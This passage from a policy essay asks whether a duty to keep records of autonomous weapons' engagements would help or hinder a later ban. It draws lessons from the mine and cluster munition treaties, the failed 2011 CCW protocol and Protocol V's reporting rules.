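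Ireland, a party to the ban, objected to a rival standard but not to every weaker rule. According to a record of its parliament, the Oireachtas (2012), the government saw value in strong, binding rules for states that could not yet join the ban, provided these were compatible with it.

The 2011 protocol never took effect, so nobody can observe what it would have done. Its defeat protected the ban from a competing treaty, but it also left states outside the ban with only general rules, such as IHL, to limit their cluster munitions. The episode is good evidence that well-informed campaigners feared legitimation, but weak evidence that the protocol would have legitimized the weapons.

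The 50 states that rejected the draft already had a ban to defend. Campaigners who rejected a recording duty for autonomous weapons now would have no comparable ban to protect, and the CCW conference in November 2026 did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

### Other explanations

Strong campaigns may explain both bans better than anything in the CCW's rules. People who had lost limbs to mines could speak at conferences, and photographs made the harm easy to understand. In 2011, the ICRC, UN agencies and the Cluster Munition Coalition worked with Norway and other governments to organise opposition to the draft, and more than half a million people signed a petition against it, as Article 36 describes.

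Another explanation is that states kept these weapons because they were militarily useful. Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails* reports that in 2011 producers of cluster munitions stressed their military purposes, while other states stressed the humanitarian costs. The departures from the Mine Ban Treaty also fit this explanation, since five governments left when they came to think they might need mines.

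The forum was also part of the explanation. States agreed on both bans only after leaving the CCW, where a few users of a weapon can block stronger rules. But the CCW review conference that ended with the 1996 mine rules also adopted a protocol banning the use and transfer of blinding laser weapons. Those lasers were not yet in regular use, while many armies relied on mines. This suggests that states can agree on a ban by consensus when few armies would have to give up a weapon they use. Autonomous weapons are closer to mines in this respect, because armed forces already use them.

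Even if each of these explanations, and a weaker rule, were simply either present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations. Mines, explosive remnants and cluster munitions provide only three cases, the last two of which overlap, and these are too few to isolate the effect of a recording duty.

### How autonomous weapons differ

Inspectors can recognise a mine or a cluster bomb by looking at it, but they cannot tell by looking whether a drone is autonomous, so records could do more to support a ban on autonomous weapons than a ban on mines or cluster bombs. Gubrud and Altmann propose using records to prove that a human made the decision. The mine treaty has no real counterpart to this, since an army cannot prove it laid no mines by producing a map.

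Campaigners against mines could also document the harm without the army's records, because a person injured by a mine knows what kind of weapon it was. The family of someone killed by a drone, however, may never learn whether a person or software chose the target, so campaigners against autonomous weapons may need records to show that there is a harm to campaign against. This is a reason to expect a recording duty to help a later ban, provided people outside the armed forces can see some of the records.

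Armies also have their own reasons to keep minefield maps and lists of unexploded munitions. Their soldiers may have to cross the same ground, and insurgents can take the explosives for new bombs. Engagement records have some similar benefits, such as helping armies find software faults, but they can also help convict the people who made the records. Even the modest compliance with Protocol V may therefore overstate how well states would comply with a recording rule for autonomous weapons.

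### What a recording duty could borrow

Combining a recording duty with prohibitions helps only if the prohibitions cover what people most object to. Both the 1996 mine rules and the failed 2011 draft contained prohibitions, but campaigners still objected because the newest weapons remained lawful. A treaty that banned crude autonomous weapons no major army wanted, and required records for the rest, would invite the same objection.

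The rule on scattered mines shows how to make a record a condition of use. A similar rule could prohibit launching an autonomous weapon unless the ground station had already stored the order, the limits and the software version. Critics could read this as permission to launch any weapon with a complete file, so the text would have to state that the other prohibitions still apply. Article 2 of the CCW already provides that nothing in the convention detracts from a state's other obligations under IHL. This addresses the legal problem, but a minister could still cite the recording rule as reassurance.

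The mine protocol also contains a much better qualifier than Protocol V's "as far as practicable", which gives investigators little to check. An army that lays long-lived anti-personnel mines in a fenced area must guard the area and clear the mines before leaving. It may stop complying only if enemy military action forces it to lose control of the area or makes compliance impossible, and it must resume if it regains control. Drafters could adapt this test to data from a weapon in flight. A state would be excused from storing the weapon's sensor data only if jamming, damage or destruction had prevented the weapon from sending them, and the ground station would have to record when contact ended. Investigators could check the state's claim against other radio data from the same area.

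The mine protocol is also more precise about who receives the records and when secrecy ends. Parties may withhold information only while one side's forces are in the other's territory, and must afterwards disclose it to the former enemy and the UN. Strike records are more sensitive, and wars can last for decades, so a similar rule for autonomous weapons might also need a fixed disclosure date. If an outside body held hashes of the records, as Altmann proposes, it could have the right to see the contents after, say, two years.
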